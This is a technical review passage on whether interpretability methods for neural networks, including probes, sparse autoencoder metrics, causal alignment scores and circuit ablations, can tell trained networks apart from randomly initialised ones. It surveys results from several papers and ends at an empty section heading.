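Another way to test whether a network uses a property is to remove the property from its activations and measure the effect. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) did this with BERT in *Amnesic Probing*. They trained a linear probe to predict the property from BERT's activations, deleted the directions the probe used, and trained a new probe on what was left. They repeated this until no linear probe could do better than always predicting the most common label. Then they passed the altered activations to BERT's final layer, which predicts words, and measured how much its accuracy fell.

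Deleting any directions might damage the model, so the researchers also deleted the same number of random directions. Before any deletion, BERT predicted words with about 94% accuracy, which was high because the words were visible in its input.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Word prediction without the property | Word prediction without random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
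| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 94.3% | 93.9% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Part of speech, 12 types | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Part of speech, 45 types | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |

Across the six properties, probe accuracy did not predict how important a property was for word prediction. The probes detected phrase boundaries well, but removing that information did not harm prediction, while removing grammatical relations, the hardest property to detect, harmed it most. An untrained network could hardly produce a false positive on this test, because it cannot predict words in the first place.

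One weakness of the method is that removing grammatical relations meant deleting 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and deleting 738 random ones was nearly as destructive. When BERT had to predict hidden words, the two deletions were equally destructive, so that test gives no evidence that BERT uses grammatical relations. However, removing phrase boundaries lowered accuracy on hidden words by about one point, slightly more than removing random directions did.

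The procedure also removes only what a linear probe can find, and it may remove related properties along with the target. To check for this, Elazar and colleagues gave the correct labels back to the model and retrained its output layer. This restored most of the accuracy for parts of speech but only 73.8% for grammatical relations. Finally, a property that is useless at the last layer may have mattered earlier, which Elazar and colleagues suggest as a possible explanation for their results on phrase boundaries.

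### Three reruns against 100 randomised networks

Most early studies compared a trained network with one or two untrained ones. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* used 100 untrained networks for each of three probing tasks, which shows how much untrained networks differ from each other. A layer of the trained network counted as better than random only if hardly any of the 100 did as well.

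In the salmon comparison, linear probes' scores on BERT were distinguishable from their scores on the random networks only in the middle layers for parts of speech, and in no layer for sentiment. The tests used 1,000 film review sentences for sentiment and 500 sentences for parts of speech. Even in the middle layers, the lead over the random networks was much smaller than the lead over guessing. The paper therefore focuses on how far a trained network's score exceeds those of the random networks, rather than on its whole score.

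The part-of-speech result is a little surprising after Zhang and Bowman's experiment, in which untrained networks did very badly when the probe was trained on only about 400 sentences. The two studies used different networks, probes and texts, so the cause of the difference is unclear. One possibility is that BERT's skip connections carry each word's vector through the random layers largely intact, which a recurrent network doesn't do.

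The third rerun concerns a more ambitious claim, that language models learn a map of the world. It repeats an experiment by Gurnee and Tegmark on Pythia-160m, a small language model. The probe predicts a place's latitude and longitude from the model's activations for the place name, averaged over the name's tokens. Its score is R², the share of the variation in the coordinates that its predictions explain. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always predicts the average location scores 0.

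The raw word vectors, before any of the model's layers, already gave an R² of about 0.45, presumably because parts of place names reveal something about the region or its language. After the vectors passed through all the layers with random weights, R² was still about 0.38. A researcher who compared the trained model only with guessing would credit its layers with geographical information that the word vectors already contained.

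But the trained layers scored slightly higher than the random networks, and by the last layers the difference was about 25 standard deviations, far too large to be chance. Even a small gain can be that many standard deviations when the random networks' scores vary very little. The claim that the layers build up a representation of space still holds after this test, but the effect is smaller than the uncorrected R² suggests.

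How much smaller depends on the null model. For the two BERT tasks, the paper randomised the whole network. For Pythia, it kept the trained word vectors and randomised only the layers above them, so the test measures what those layers add. The word vectors are also learned in training, so a test of whether the whole model has learned any geography should count their contribution too. None of this shows that Pythia uses the coordinates, which would take an experiment like Elazar and colleagues'.

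### Controls in 2025 and 2026

Hewitt and Liang's control task is still in use. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) assigned a random part of speech to every word in its dataset and re-labelled the training and test sentences accordingly. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research for AI safety, presents selectivity as the baseline for judging a probe's accuracy and interprets high selectivity as a sign that the representation "genuinely encodes" the property. But Hewitt and Liang's untrained network had a selectivity of 20.6, which is a reason not to conclude from high selectivity that a network learned to encode the property.

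Researchers have also adapted the control to new kinds of probe. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether transplanting an activation from the step-by-step reasoning a language model writes before answering will let the model solve the task. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often than later ones, so a probe could score well just by detecting an activation's position in the reasoning.

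The paper therefore trains control probes on two kinds of altered labels. In one, all activations from the same position share a random label, which a probe can learn only by recognising the position. In the other, the paper shuffles the real labels among activations from the same position. Each position keeps its success rate, so a control probe can still learn that early activations succeed more often, but it can't learn to tell successes from failures at the same position. All 50 main probes scored higher than this second control, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. The average difference in score, called selectivity, was 0.263 on the language model Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.284 on Llama 3.1 8B. Position alone therefore can't explain the probes' success. A random-word control would not have tested for this, because the easy shortcut in this task was the activation's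 position, not the word's identity.

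## Sparse autoencoders that score well on random networks

A sparse autoencoder splits a network's activations into tens of thousands of latents. It needs no labels, unlike a probe, which can only find properties that a researcher has thought of and labelled in advance. Researchers must then work out what each latent stands for, and because there are too many to check by hand, they rely on automatic scores. In 2025, Heap and colleagues found that several of these scores were often about as good for networks with random weights as for trained ones.

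### How a sparse autoencoder works

A single neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things. According to the superposition hypothesis, this happens because the network represents more concepts than it has neurons. Each concept has its own direction in the space of activations, and the concepts rarely interfere because only a few are present at once. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) tried to recover these directions from a one-layer language model. They split 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, many of them easy to interpret.

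The autoencoder has two parts. The encoder turns an activation x into a long list of latents h, and the decoder tries to rebuild x from them:

h = ReLU(W_E x + b_E)

x̂ = W_D h + b_D

Each latent has its own column in W_D, which is the direction it adds to the reconstruction when it is active. Training minimises a loss, written here as in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025):

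L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is the sum of all the latents' activations multiplied by a constant λ, so every active latent increases the loss. Suppose x is (2, 2). Two latents with directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) can rebuild it with an activation of 2 each, for a penalty of 4λ. One latent with direction (0.71, 0.71) can rebuild it with an activation of 2.83, for a penalty of 2.83λ, so if this combination is common, training favours a single latent for it. Many newer designs drop the penalty and keep only the k largest latents for each x. The basic version is TopK.

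The loss does not depend on what the network does with x. An autoencoder can do well on any vectors that are sums of a few recurring directions, whether or not a trained network produced them.

### What the usual scores measure

SAEBench is the standard collection of tests for sparse autoencoders. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) describes and audits it. Four kinds of score matter most here.

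- Explained variance measures how well the autoencoder rebuilds activations. It is 1 minus the average squared error divided by the variance of the activations, so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the average activation.
- The auto-interpretability score tests the descriptions that a language model writes for the latents. In the SAEBench version, it is the share of new texts for which a second language model correctly predicts whether the latent is active.
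- Sparse probing trains a probe on only a few latents, sometimes a single one, to recognise something such as a person's profession or the language of a text. A high score means that a few latents capture the concept.
- Causal editing, in a test called RAVEL, swaps latents to change one fact and leave others alone. After a successful edit, the model might say that Paris is in Japan but still that people in Paris speak French. The score averages the success at changing the target fact and at preserving the others.

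### Trained and random Pythia models

Heap and colleagues trained TopK autoencoders on five Pythia language models, with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. Each autoencoder had 64 latents for every number in the activation and kept 32 latents active at a time. They compared five versions of each model:

- the trained model
- the model's saved weights from before training began
- the trained model with every weight redrawn at random, keeping the mean and variance of each weight matrix
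- the same, except that the vectors for individual tokens kept their trained values
- a noise control, which kept the trained weights but replaced each token's input vector with fresh random noise every time the token appeared.

In the noise control, the network receives a different vector each time "river" appears, so nothing in the activations can reliably indicate the word. Heap and colleagues expected descriptions of the latents in this control to be useless.

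The language model Llama 3.1 70B wrote descriptions of 100 latents sampled from each autoencoder. In the main test, called fuzzing, the same model was given texts with some tokens marked and had to judge from the description whether the right tokens were marked. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect judgement would score 1.

On the largest Pythia model, the auto-interpretability scores for the trained and random networks overlapped across the layers, while the noise control scored close to chance. On reconstruction measures, the random networks were generally closer to the trained one than to the noise control. The result depended on model size: random versions of the smallest model had relatively low auto-interpretability scores, and the gap between trained and random networks narrowed as the models grew. Heap and colleagues got similar results on the two models where they trained the autoencoders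 on ten times as much text.

The choice of null model also affected the results. Networks with redrawn weights resembled the trained network more than the saved untrained ones did, especially in the larger models. Heap and colleagues suspect that this is because training changes the overall size of the weights, and redrawing them preserves the new size. A researcher who compared the trained network only with the saved untrained one would therefore see a larger difference, part of which might have nothing to do with learned concepts.

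The auto-interpretability score was also insensitive to the quality of the autoencoder. Heap and colleagues trained a much smaller autoencoder on the billion-parameter model, with only four latents active at a time. It reconstructed the activations clearly worse than the full-sized autoencoder, but its latents scored about as well.

The entropy of a latent's activity across tokens measures how closely the latent is tied to particular tokens. A latent that is active only on "river" has an entropy of zero, while one that is equally active on eight tokens has an entropy of three bits. This entropy rose with depth in the trained networks but not in the random ones. In random networks, latents that covered more tokens tended to have worse descriptions. The trained networks had some latents that covered many tokens and still had good descriptions, as one would expect of a learned concept, but an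 average over 100 latents hides this difference.

The descriptions can make a random network look more sophisticated than it is. In a 6.9-billion-parameter network with every weight redrawn, one latent activated most strongly on the token "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". The language model described the latent as responding to nouns for people or entities with authority over something. Someone who read only that description could think the random network had a concept of authority.

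Heap and colleagues first circulated their paper as *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* and later retitled it *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. The new title suggests that the fault lies with the metrics instead of the autoencoders. It fits the evidence better, because the latents did differ between trained and random transformers. The older reading persists in *The Signs Were Always There* (Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang, 2026), which cites the paper under its old title and says that it raises doubt about how much of what autoencoders find reflects the trained model.

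### Why a random network has readable latents

Heap and colleagues offer two hypotheses. The first is that language is already sparse and random layers preserve this. Suppose a vector x is a sum of a few directions out of a large set, plus noise:

x = Dz + ε

The columns of D are the directions, and z says how strongly each is present, with most of its entries zero. If a layer multiplies x by a random matrix W, the result is

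Wx = (WD)z + Wε

The directions are now the columns of WD, but z hasn't changed, so the same few concepts are present in the same amounts. If "river" had its own direction before the layer, it still has one afterwards, and an autoencoder can find it. Real layers also contain non-linear steps, so this argument is only approximate for them, but in a small simulation the sparse structure survived these steps too.

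The second hypothesis is that random networks create sparse structure or strengthen it. Heap and colleagues generated sparse data and Gaussian noise, and trained autoencoders on both. The sparse data was much easier to rebuild from a few latents. When they passed both through a small random network, most of the difference disappeared, which suggests that the network's output is fairly sparse whatever the input. Word vectors also became easier to rebuild after a random network had processed them.

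Heap and colleagues leave open which explanation matters more. Their noise control gives some reason to think that sparsity the network creates by itself can't be enough for readable latents, though it could still explain good reconstruction scores. A description can predict a latent's activity only if the latent depends on the text, and the descriptions stopped working when the researchers broke the link between tokens and their vectors.

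In *Position*, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) connect this result to the 2018 work on saliency maps. They treat both as examples of an open problem, which is how to distinguish patterns in the input, the model's processing of it, and researchers' own ideas. A saliency map that redraws the outline of a bird and a latent that detects "Stark" both describe the input correctly, but neither description requires a trained network.

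### Scores that did separate trained from random networks

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues trained an autoencoder on a version of their one-layer model with random weights. They found many latents for single tokens, such as "span", "file" and "nature". Other latents responded to seemingly arbitrary parts of recognisable material, such as computer code, and the researchers couldn't find sensible interpretations for them. Heap and colleagues acknowledge that auto-interpretability scores effectively separated the trained model from the random one in that study. This fits their own finding that the gap is larger in small models.

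Heap and colleagues also cite a study of transformers trained on chess games, in which autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained weights than from random ones. They suggest that language is unusual because its concepts are often rare and have their own words, such as "serendipitous". A knight fork, in which one knight attacks two pieces, need not be rare. It is also a relation between several pieces, so no single input token identifies it, and a random network has no existing direction to pass on.

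More recent studies have looked for better metrics. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2, changing only their random starting weights. They counted a latent as reappearing in another run if that run had a latent with a similar direction (a cosine of at least 0.7). About 52% of latents were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. When they repeated this on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable latents fell sharply and unstable ones predominated. Descriptions of the random model's latents could still get high auto-interpretability scores.

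In the trained model, the unstable latents were more often about spelling. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of their descriptions, compared with 11.3% for stable latents. Removing unstable latents also harmed the model's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable latents. Stability therefore seems to be related to which latents matter, as well as to whether the model is trained.

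*Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) found another difference using two autoencoders trained with the same recipe, one on a small language model, SmolLM2-135M, and one on a random copy of it. A measure of geometric unevenness in the autoencoder's directions stayed close to its minimum for the random copy and was higher for the trained model in all ten layers tested. The paper notes that this is only one pair of models.

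The most thorough test comes from particle physics. In *What does the Particle Transformer know about QCD?*, Neeraj and Sarkar (2026) studied a network that classifies jets, the sprays of particles from collisions at the Large Hadron Collider. One control was the same network with random weights. For the other, they shuffled each of the 128 numbers in the trained network's activations separately across particles, which preserves the distribution of each number but destroys the relationships between the numbers.

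Reconstruction didn't distinguish the trained network from the random one. The autoencoders left 0.6% to 6.5% of the variance unexplained for the trained network and 0.6% to 3.7% for the random one. Neeraj and Sarkar then tested the latents more directly. In the causal test, they removed a latent's contribution and measured how much the network's class scores changed. In the alignment test, they checked whether a latent tracked a known physical quantity, such as the mass of the jet. These are the results for the deeper of two layers.

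| Share of latents that passed | Trained network | Random weights | Shuffled activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal test | 7.5% | 0.27% | 0.37% |
| Alignment with known physics | 14.8% | 0.05% | 4.1% |

The latents as a population clearly depend on training. But no individual latent passed both of these tests and a stability test after correction for multiple comparisons, the same kind of correction that removed the dead salmon's brain activity. With an earlier, weaker control, 58 had passed. A physicist could therefore say that the trained network has many more physically meaningful latents than the controls, but couldn't be confident about any particular latent.

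The stability test that worked on GPT-2 didn't work here. At a stricter cosine similarity threshold of 0.9, between 1% and 9% of the trained network's latents reappeared in another run, compared with up to 32% for the shuffled activations. Shuffling leaves only the structure of the individual numbers, which is easy to recover in every run, so a latent can be reproducible because it captures something trivial.

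### Randomising the autoencoder instead of the model

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained language model and randomised parts of the autoencoder. If this partly random autoencoder scores as well as a fully trained one, the score is not evidence that the autoencoder learned the right directions, however much the language model has learned.

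They began with artificial activations built from known directions. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each activation by adding up about 20 of them. In the more realistic version, the most common direction appeared about once in 16 activations and the rarest about once in 300,000. Then they checked how many of the directions each autoencoder had found.

All four designs explained 71% of the variance in this version. TopK recovered 43% of the features, while the other three (BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka) recovered 7% to 9%. Explained variance therefore did not reflect that TopK had found about five times as many features as the others.

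The figure of 7% to 9% understates how much the autoencoders captured, because they found mainly the most common features. The most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all occurrences. But rarity can't explain the results of the simpler version, in which every feature was equally common. The same three designs explained about 67% of the variance in that version but recovered almost none of the features. BatchTopK, for example, found 3 of the 3,200. The task was possible, since TopK found 99.9% of them.

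For real activations nobody has the true directions, so Korznikov and colleagues compared fully trained autoencoders with three restricted ones:

- With a frozen decoder, the direction of each latent stays at its random starting value, and only the encoder learns when to activate it.
- With a frozen encoder, each latent responds to a fixed random combination of the activation's numbers. The autoencoder learns the threshold and the decoder.
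- With a soft-frozen decoder, each direction can move during training, but its cosine with the random starting direction must stay at 0.8 or above.

The main results are for BatchTopK autoencoders on a middle layer of the language model Gemma-2-2B. According to the paper's summary, the baselines match fully trained autoencoders, scoring 0.79 against 0.85 on explained variance, 0.87 against 0.90 on auto-interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing. But no single baseline achieved all four scores. The sparse probing score comes from the frozen decoder and the other three from the soft-frozen decoder, which scored only 0.66 on sparse probing.

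The soft-frozen decoder is also much less random than it sounds. A direction of length 1 with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point is 0.8 times the starting direction plus 0.6 times a direction at right angles to it (0.8² + 0.6² = 1). Training can change that second direction freely, so a soft-frozen latent can reach a cosine of about 0.6 with a concept's true direction. This is roughly 30 times what chance would give, since activations in Gemma-2-2B have 2,304 numbers and two random directions in a space that large typically have a cosine of about 0.02.

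Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a random starting direction has almost no chance of having a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with any given concept. They conclude that the good scores must come from combining nearly random directions. The calculation rules out near-perfect alignment, but a learned component of 0.6 still allows partial alignment. The encoder is also free to learn when each latent should be active, and auto-interpretability scores depend only on that.

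Korznikov and colleagues also tried tighter limits. The last row of this table shows a decoder frozen at the same kind of random initialization, so its directions have no learned component.

| Minimum cosine with random start | Largest learned component | Explained variance | Sparse probing, one latent | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit (fully trained) | 1 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
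| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| 1 (frozen) | 0 | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.56 |

Explained variance and causal editing both fall sharply in the last row, so these scores do depend on learned directions, though even a small learned component raises them considerably. Sparse probing drops when the limit is first imposed and then hardly changes, even when the directions are completely random. The best frozen decoder, whose random directions had the same overall spread as real activations, scored 0.69 on sparse probing. Korznikov and colleagues explain that with tens of thousands of latents, some will correlate with almost any concept by chance. Their criticism is better supported for sparse probing than for the other three scores.

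The frozen encoder did worse than full training on every score, with 0.48 for explained variance and 0.64 for both sparse probing and causal editing. About 30% of its latents still had auto-interpretability scores above 0.7. Random combinations of a trained model's activations can therefore be readable, but much less often than learned ones. *Autointerpretation finds sparse coding beats alternatives*, an early post that compared learned latents with random directions and single neurons, also found that the learned latents did better.

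Across three layers of two language models, full training was significantly better than the restricted versions in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for sparse probing and 20 of 30 for causal editing. Saying that the restricted versions "match" full training is therefore too strong for most of the comparisons. Each autoencoder had only three random starts, so some of the other comparisons may have shown no significant difference because there was too little data.

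Other ties reflect a weak test. On Llama-3-8B, one frozen autoencoder explained none of the variance and scored exactly at chance on sparse probing. Yet it scored 0.485 for causal editing, compared with 0.527 for the fully trained version. This is probably because the score gives equal weight to changing the target fact and preserving the others, so an edit that does nothing gets about half the maximum score. The fully trained autoencoder did barely better than that.

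Chanin measured how much the scores vary between runs on the same autoencoder. For sparse probing with one latent, a difference between two single runs on the autoencoder he tested is reliable only if it is at least 0.035. The gap between 0.69 and 0.72 is smaller than that. For auto-interpretability the threshold was 0.016, so the gap between the soft-frozen and fully trained versions is probably real but small.

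Worse, two other SAEBench scores can rate an untrained autoencoder above a trained one. Both measure how removing the latents most associated with a concept affects probes. When Chanin removed the top 500 latents, both scores fell as the autoencoder trained. He recommends that researchers stop using them. The most reliable test was a version of sparse probing with 113 datasets instead of the usual five, but even that did not reliably distinguish similar designs.

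Korznikov and colleagues say their findings are a criticism of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, not a rejection of the method. Heap and colleagues say much the same about their results. Both papers leave open whether a better score would show that the latents are useful.

### Results on practical tasks

One way to test sparse autoencoders is to use their latents for a practical task. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published negative results on such downstream tasks and said it was giving research on sparse autoencoders lower priority. In the same year, even simple baselines outperformed sparse autoencoders on the AxBench benchmark at steering language models, which means changing their behaviour by altering activations. Korznikov and colleagues cite both results as reasons for their tests.

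Unlike a randomisation test, these evaluations compare an autoencoder with simpler methods that also use the trained model. An autoencoder could describe real learned structure and still lose to a method built for one task, because the autoencoder has to describe everything in the activations. The negative results therefore don't show that latents are insensitive to the model, but they do give reason to doubt that good auto-interpretability scores lead to useful tools.

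Nalagatla and colleagues give an example of how little training some tasks need. They built a dictionary of 16,000 concepts directly from the weights that Gemma 3 4B uses to choose its next token, without training an autoencoder or running any text through the model. On four text classification tasks, a probe using one concept reached 83.7% accuracy, compared with 89.1% for a probe using one latent from a trained autoencoder. With 50 concepts or latents, the two kinds of probe performed equally well.

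The dictionary still depends on what the model learned, because it comes from the trained weights. A related method in the same paper looks for dimensions whose signs agree across words for the same concept. It detected nearly all of the 175 test concepts in trained models but at most 11 in models with random weights. The method needs no training of its own, but it is far more sensitive to the model's training than the auto-interpretability score is.

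The best recent evidence in favour of autoencoders comes from *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026). It uses latents to find matching entries in collections of biomedical terms and formal mathematics, and gives more weight to latents that are rarely active. Since this weighting alone might explain the results, the paper replaced the learned encoder with a random one that had the same number of latents and about the same average number active. Under a rule set in advance, the paper would keep its title only if the learned latents were significantly better in at least 12 of 16 comparisons.

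On the biomedical tasks, the learned latents scored 0.10 to 0.13 higher than the random ones, on a scale where 1 means the correct match always comes first. The random latents also scored lower there than the original activations. The control wasn't perfect, since the random encoder's activity was less evenly spread and 11% of its latents never became active on the sample used to calibrate it. But a random encoder came much closer to a learned one in Korznikov and colleagues' sparse probing test, so this kind of task seems better for showing what the autoencoder has learned.

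Another defence is that researchers should judge latents in groups. Gerasimov and colleagues found that even the unstable latents, which rarely reappear individually, together cover much the same region of activation space in every run, though different runs seem to divide that region differently. They reproduced this in a simulation by placing 20 true features in a space of only two dimensions. Neeraj and Sarkar, who couldn't certify any single latent, removed whole groups associated with one physical quantity and compared the damage with the effect of removing random groups of similar strength. The results from every autoencoder they tested supported the conclusion that the network relies on jet mass.

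Korznikov and colleagues reply that people label and steer latents one at a time, so a description that only holds for a group undermines the main uses of the method. They also tested small groups by giving the probe five latents instead of one. The fully trained version then outperformed the best restricted version by 3% to 8%. They consider this advantage marginal, but in five of the six settings they tested, it was larger than the advantage with a single latent.

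## Causal alignments and circuits found in random networks

Probes and autoencoders can score highly on untrained networks, so many researchers turned to interventions, in which they change an activation and observe the effect on the output. Elazar and colleagues, for example, deleted grammatical properties. Researchers have since found causal explanations in random networks too. Interventions had seemed immune to the earlier failures because an untrained network that can't do a task seems to have no method to discover.

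### Swapping activations between two inputs

In an interchange intervention, a researcher runs the network on two inputs, called the base and the source. They copy some activations from the source run into the base run and let the network finish. They also copy the corresponding values in an algorithm the network might be using. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of these interventions for which the network and the algorithm give the same output.

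Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, give a small example. A network receives two inputs, each 0 or 1, and computes whether both are 1:

h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂

h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

It answers "true" if h₁ + h₂ is above 1.8, which is correct for all four possible inputs. Suppose we guess that h₁ stores the first input and h₂ the second. With (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, swapping the first input in the algorithm gives "1 and 1", which is true. In the network, h₁ becomes 0.60 and h₂ stays at 0.94, so the total is 1.54 and the answer is false. This is the only disagreement among the 16 possible pairs of base and source, so the IIA is 15/16, or about 94%.

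The guess was wrong about where the network stores its inputs. Rotating the pair (h₁, h₂) by 20 degrees recovers x₁ and x₂ exactly, and swapping the rotated numbers gives an IIA of 100%. Geiger and colleagues' method, distributed alignment search, uses gradient descent to find such rotations in larger networks.

The method found a perfect alignment in a language model that judges whether one sentence follows from another. The algorithm had a variable for whether one word implies another, as "dog" implies "mammal". But further analysis showed that the aligned activations stored the identities of the two words, not the relation between them. So even in a trained network, an IIA of 100% did not show that the network had computed the variable at that location.

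### Why a flexible map can fit any algorithm

A rotation is one kind of alignment map, which is a reversible function that translates activations into new coordinates, some of which stand for the algorithm's variables. Nothing in the definition of a causal alignment requires the map to be a rotation, or even linear. Sutter and colleagues proved that if any reversible map is allowed, every algorithm for a task aligns perfectly with every network that meets five conditions:

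- The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, at every layer.
- At every layer, some activation can produce each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to fit the algorithm's steps in order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

Because every input produces a distinct activation, a sufficiently complex map can identify the input from the activation. It can then compute the algorithm's variables for that input and give each variable its own coordinate, using the spare coordinates to store the remaining information. After a swap, the map can convert the altered coordinates back into an activation that makes the remaining layers produce the algorithm's answer. The third condition guarantees that such an activation exists. The map therefore computes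 the algorithm, and the network only has to preserve the input and respond to the activation it receives.

The fifth condition excludes random networks from the theorem. If the researcher swaps nothing, the map returns the original activation, so the network has to get the right answer by itself. The theorem also shows only that a perfect map exists, not that anyone could learn it from a limited number of examples. Sutter and colleagues compare the map in the proof to extreme overfitting.

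### Experiments on random networks

Sutter and colleagues' experiments included random networks. In their first task, a three-layer network had to decide whether two pairs of vectors both match or both differ. The most flexible maps were neural networks, with up to ten layers in the main experiments. With the most complex map, a randomly initialised network reached an IIA of over 80% for an algorithm that checks each pair separately and then compares the results. Not every algorithm fitted in practice. One that copies the first vector stayed at around 50% even in the trained network, probably because the map was too small.

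The second task used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Given a prompt such as "Anna and Ben went to the shop. Ben gave a book to", the model should continue with "Anna". The algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver is the first or the second person named. Replacing its value with the one from a sentence where the first person is the giver changes the algorithm's answer to "Ben".

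With a non-linear map, the IIA was perfect for random models of every size. It was lower for the fully trained models with 31 million and 70 million parameters, which never learned the task. A researcher relying on IIA alone would therefore rate the untrained versions as better implementations of the algorithm than the trained ones. Sutter and colleagues suggest that late in training the small models' activations become concentrated in a few directions, which makes the information harder for the map to use.

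Sutter and colleagues measured these scores on examples that they had not used to train the map, so an ordinary held-out test did not reveal the problem. It appeared in a harder test, where the IIA was low on sentences containing only names that were absent from the training sentences.

The IIA also depended on the complexity of the map. The model with 410 million parameters began to learn the task at around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map gave an almost perfect IIA from the start of training. One- and two-layer maps reached a perfect score only later in training. The largest map's score was therefore insensitive to training, but smaller maps could reach that score only after the model had been trained for longer.

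### Restricting the maps to linear ones

A rotation can only mix the numbers in an activation, so it can't compute whether two vectors are equal or store an answer for each sentence. If a rotation gives a high IIA, the network must be doing most of the computation. In the Pythia experiment, the IIA of linear maps roughly followed the model's own performance and came close to perfect only at the end of training.

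Using linear maps doesn't solve the problem completely. They sometimes had a higher IIA than the model's accuracy on the task, which suggests that they too can learn part of it. Sutter and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which causal methods scored above chance on random networks.

The restriction also has a drawback, because it relies on the assumption that networks store information linearly, and there is evidence that some, including recurrent networks trained on sequences, don't. In the trained network that compared pairs of vectors, the linear maps' IIA fell substantially at the third layer, while the non-linear maps' IIA stayed close to perfect. Either the information was still there in a non-linear form, or the non-linear map was computing it, and we can't tell which from the IIA. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma and compare it to the dispute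 over how powerful a probe should be. They recommend linear maps only when researchers have reason to think the features they are looking for are linear.

### Circuits and the two-pathway example

Alignment starts with an algorithm and looks for it in the network, whereas circuit research usually starts with the network itself. A circuit is a subset of the network's components and connections that supposedly carries out one task. To test a circuit, researchers ablate everything outside it, replacing those signals with uninformative ones, and check whether the output stays the same.

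The replacement activations can be set to zero or taken from a similar input that lacks the key information. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) describes a task in which a model completes "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a number above 73. Changing 1973 to 1901 keeps the meaning but removes that constraint, so activations from the altered sentence can replace the original ones.

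A simple measure of a circuit is its error, the share of inputs for which its output differs from the full network's. This measure doesn't consider whether the outputs are correct, so a circuit in a random network can have zero error even if the network's outputs are useless.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* uses a tiny network to show a further problem with ablation. The input X is 0 or 1. Two components, A and B, copy X, and the output is 1 if A or B is 1. Ablating a component sets it to 0.

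| What remains | Output for X = 1 | Output for X = 0 | Output for X = 0 with A set to 1 | Output for X = 0 with B set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full network | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A and B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The usual ablation test uses only the first two columns of outputs, where "A only", "B only" and "A and B" all match the full network perfectly. Preferring the smallest circuit makes things worse, because it rules out "A and B", the only complete description, and still gives no reason to choose between A and B. If a researcher ablates one component at a time, the output stays the same because the other component still works, so they could conclude that neither matters.

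The last two columns distinguish the circuits. If we set A to 1 while X is 0, the full network outputs 1, but the circuit with only B still outputs 0. Setting B to 1 rules out the circuit with only A in the same way. These are interchange interventions, since 1 is the value that A or B would have if X were 1. They work because they let us compare each circuit with the network under the same change, as well as in normal operation.

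We knew which components to set here because we knew how the network worked. In a large network, finding interventions that distinguish the candidates is an open problem. Real models also often have backup pathways, so other components can compensate when a researcher ablates an important one.

### Checking every circuit in a toy network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks small enough for them to check every possible circuit. One network computed XOR, which is true if exactly one of two inputs is true, using two hidden layers of three neurons each. The explanation was not unique at any stage:

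- Many different circuits had an error of zero.
- A single circuit had several valid interpretations, meaning that its neurons could stand for different sets of logic gates.
- Both of the candidate algorithms that they tested had an IIA of 100%.
- The same algorithm aligned perfectly with several different groups of neurons.

A circuit for XOR needs to match only four answers, one for each possible input, so perfect matches are probably easier to find than in a language model. Still, Méloux and colleagues checked all the solutions, so their large number did not result from a poor search. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, many incompatible circuits remain even when they must be as small as possible, and such searches also find many explanations in random networks.

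Most of this evidence concerns trained networks, so it shows that explanations aren't unique, not that they are insensitive to training. Méloux and colleagues discuss whether non-uniqueness matters. Someone who only wants to predict or control a network may be satisfied with any explanation that works, but someone who claims that a network computes XOR in a particular way needs evidence against the alternatives.

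### Testing published circuits

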